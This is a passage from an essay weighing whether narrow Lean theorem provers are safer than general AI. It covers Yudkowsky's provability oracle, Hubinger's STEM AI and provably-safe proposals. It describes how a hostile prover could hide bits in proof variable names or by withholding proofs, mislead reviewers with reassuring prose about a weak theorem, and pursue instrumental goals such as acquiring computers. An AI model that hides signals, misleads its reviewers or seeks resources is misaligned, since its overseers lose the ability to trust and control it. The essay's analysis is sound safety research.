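If a prover's weights contain no knowledge of people or of the prover itself, copies of those weights won't either. But a rule that the prover may output only Lean applies to one installation, and the next user can remove it.

A model can still acquire the missing knowledge later, though. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could use the missing biology if someone put it in the prompt, and Shah's very capable system could learn about people by itself. The absence mainly makes the knowledge slower and harder to acquire. If a narrow prover needed 10,000 steps of retraining where a retrained general model needed 50, that would be a large safety advantage, but it would not show that the narrow prover can never trick anyone.

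### The case for a narrow channel

On the other hand, knowledge about people is of little use to a prover that outputs only checked Lean code. Its reward never depended on persuading anyone, and Lean code is a poor way to persuade people.

Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* takes this idea to its extreme. Two characters discuss how to make a question-answering AI safe. One keeps adding restrictions, such as putting the AI in a sealed chamber on the Moon, telling it nothing about people and limiting its answers to a few bits, while the other finds ways they could fail. Even if the AI only chooses the better of two policies, a hostile AI could choose the one that serves it best. They finally agree on a system that may only try to prove theorems chosen in advance. A verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise, and then thermite destroys the system.

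This works better than the choice between policies because a hostile system can recommend a bad policy but cannot prove a false theorem, provided the verifier has no exploitable bug. A 1 can therefore be trusted regardless of the system's knowledge or goals, but a 0 may mean that the system withheld a proof. By withholding proofs, it could send at most 100 bits with 100 theorems. To gain anything from them, it would have to predict what people will do after each result, which is one of the few remaining uses for a model of people.

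How far the argument applies to real provers depends on what they output besides a verdict.

**A bare proof.** Users normally want to see the proof, and many of its details can vary without making it invalid. If it has 50 variable names and the prover can choose each from eight equally good options, the names alone can carry 150 bits, enough for about 19 characters of ordinary text. That might matter if another program were looking for a signal, but it is a weak way to influence a reader who doesn't know the code. A program can also rename the variables and remove the comments, which DeepSeek-Prover-V2 sometimes adds in English even in its Lean-only mode. After this cleaning, the narrow-channel argument seems convincing to me, but only for the proof itself, because a person who uses the proof still has to know what it proves.

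Suppose a company asks a prover to verify a sorting program and explain the proof in prose. The formal statement requires only that the output be in increasing order, which a program that always returns an empty list satisfies. Lean accepts the proof, and the prover writes that the program sorts correctly. A reader who would otherwise have noticed the gap in the statement may now not look for it. This can happen without any intent to deceive, but it will happen more often the better the prover knows what readers find reassuring.

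The audit problem also arises in the part of the output that Lean doesn't check. Training on whether Lean accepts a proof gives the prover no direct reward for being reassuring. But developers also read samples when they choose between versions, and Kumar and Garrabrant point out that rejecting outputs that look wrong favours versions whose faults are harder to see. They consider this pressure weaker than direct training, and it would exist even for a system without human models. A reviewer can reduce the risk of being misled by reading the formal statement before the explanation.

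**An agent with tools.** A proving agent can edit files, run programs and send instructions to its copies long before Lean checks the finished proof. Lean checks only the final file, not these actions. Locking the theorem stops the agent from weakening it but doesn't stop the agent from messaging a colleague or searching someone's documents. The channel is no longer narrow, so safety depends on which tools the agent has and how it uses them, as with any general model. The best provers of 2026 work this way, so the argument is weakest for the systems that developers have most reason to use.

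### Hubinger's own doubts

Hubinger doubted that even a pure STEM AI, without this inherited knowledge, would be safe. He thought the best possible STEM AIs would probably have instrumental goals that put them at odds with humans. Instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, help with almost any other goal. A system can try to acquire more computers for proving theorems without any knowledge of the people who own them.

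He hoped that a model which never considers anything outside its subject would not develop such goals in practice. He expected the absence of human models to help as well, since modelling an agent makes a system more likely to become one. A prover with inherited human models loses some of this protection too, even if it never speaks to anyone.

The sandbox check also has a gap, because a model that stays inside the sandbox could build one that doesn't. For example, a prover asked for a faster way to solve some family of equations might design a learning program whose reasoning nobody has restricted. Hubinger saw two possible remedies: developers could try to prevent the model from searching internally for the best way to reach an objective, or they could allow such searches only if they are myopic. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard and ignores the output's later consequences.

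Preventing internal search seems a bad fit for a prover, which probably has to compare different approaches to a proof. Myopia is a more natural fit, because each attempt is rewarded only for its own proof and not for anything that happens afterwards. But this kind of reward doesn't guarantee a myopic model, and an agent that works for days on a library of connected lemmas has more reason to plan ahead.

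A STEM AI could not do alignment work itself, so Hubinger suggested using it to work on technologies that might help indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). He was unsure that this would work.

Some researchers see a more direct use for provers. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that people can check a proof whether or not the AI that wrote it is aligned. If someone can state formally what a machine must never do, even an untrusted prover can help show that a design obeys the rule. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, a document for the British funding agency ARIA, suggests that combining mathematical proofs with scientific models of the world may make powerful AI beneficial without harm.

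The hard part is finding the right statement to prove. One of Yudkowsky's characters says that his research group seldom knew exactly which theorem it wanted, and estimates that a perfect proving machine would have advanced its work by a week or a month. That estimate fits research whose basic concepts are still unclear. It seems too pessimistic for software, where engineers can often say what a program should do. A prover that understands people could also help them write better statements, but they would then be relying on its judgement about whether a statement is the right one, which is the one thing Lean can't check.

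### Is the proposal still available?

One view is that the question is already settled. The leading models were trained on internet text and can plausibly simulate much of human life, so developers would have to drastically change how they build AI to make a scientific assistant confined to its subject.

This is largely right about what leading developers want. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that the company reached gold-medal level in 2025 "not via narrow, task-specific methodology". Scientific American (2025) reports that the three-person team behind the result wanted a system that could handle ambiguity and nuance, as many real-world tasks require, as well as complex mathematics. A network that knows only mathematics would be a failure for a developer with that aim, even if it won the gold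 medal.

But this shows only that developers passed over the narrow route. Someone could still train another network like AlphaProof's proof network or the first AlphaGeometry, which are both much closer to the proposal than any retrained chat model. It no longer looks possible, though, to save effort by taking an existing general model and relying on mathematical training to make it narrow.

In 2021 Garrabrant suggested that AI would have developed along something like his preferred path if nobody had worried about safety, because the field was just trying to solve problems. Shah disagreed, expecting developers to turn to human feedback anyway because it is much easier than writing down a reward. Garrabrant conceded that this might be true. Lean provided the developers of provers with a reward that needs no human feedback, but the provers had already learned about people from their pretraining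 text.

### Provers as a partial version

Some people have nevertheless defended provers as a step in the right direction. In February 2022, OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* announced a Lean prover that could solve school competition problems. In the online discussion *OpenAI solves some formal math olympiad problems*, one commenter called such research very harmful and asked the company to stop. Another found it strange to single out this work and considered it some of the best capabilities research from an alignment perspective, citing STEM AI and *Thoughts on Human Models* as reasons.

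The objectors had two replies. The first was that a machine that gets better at proofs is also getting better at programming, and perhaps at building AI, because a mathematical result called the Curry–Howard correspondence lets us read proofs as programs. For instance, the proof of "q and p" from "p and q" is also a program that takes a pair and returns it in the opposite order. The defence answered that writing an AI is not the same as running it. The second reply was that alignment mostly lacks definitions and theorem statements, so a machine for proofs would not help much. A defender expected that a system that had proved many theorems might learn to propose them, as human mathematicians sometimes do.

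The defence is plausible as a comparison between tasks. A prover needs less understanding of people than a system for sales or companionship does, and its training rewards that understanding less. Shah would not have put resources into avoiding human models altogether, but thought it worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

The argument from *Thoughts on Human Models* is much weaker as a claim about what a particular prover lacks. The prover OpenAI announced in 2022 used a language model to find proofs and then trained on the proofs it found. OpenAI's earlier prover, GPT-f, had done better with pretraining on general web text than with no pretraining, so the later one may well have been pretrained on similar text. If so, the argument applies better to AlphaProof's proof network than to the OpenAI prover it was used to defend.
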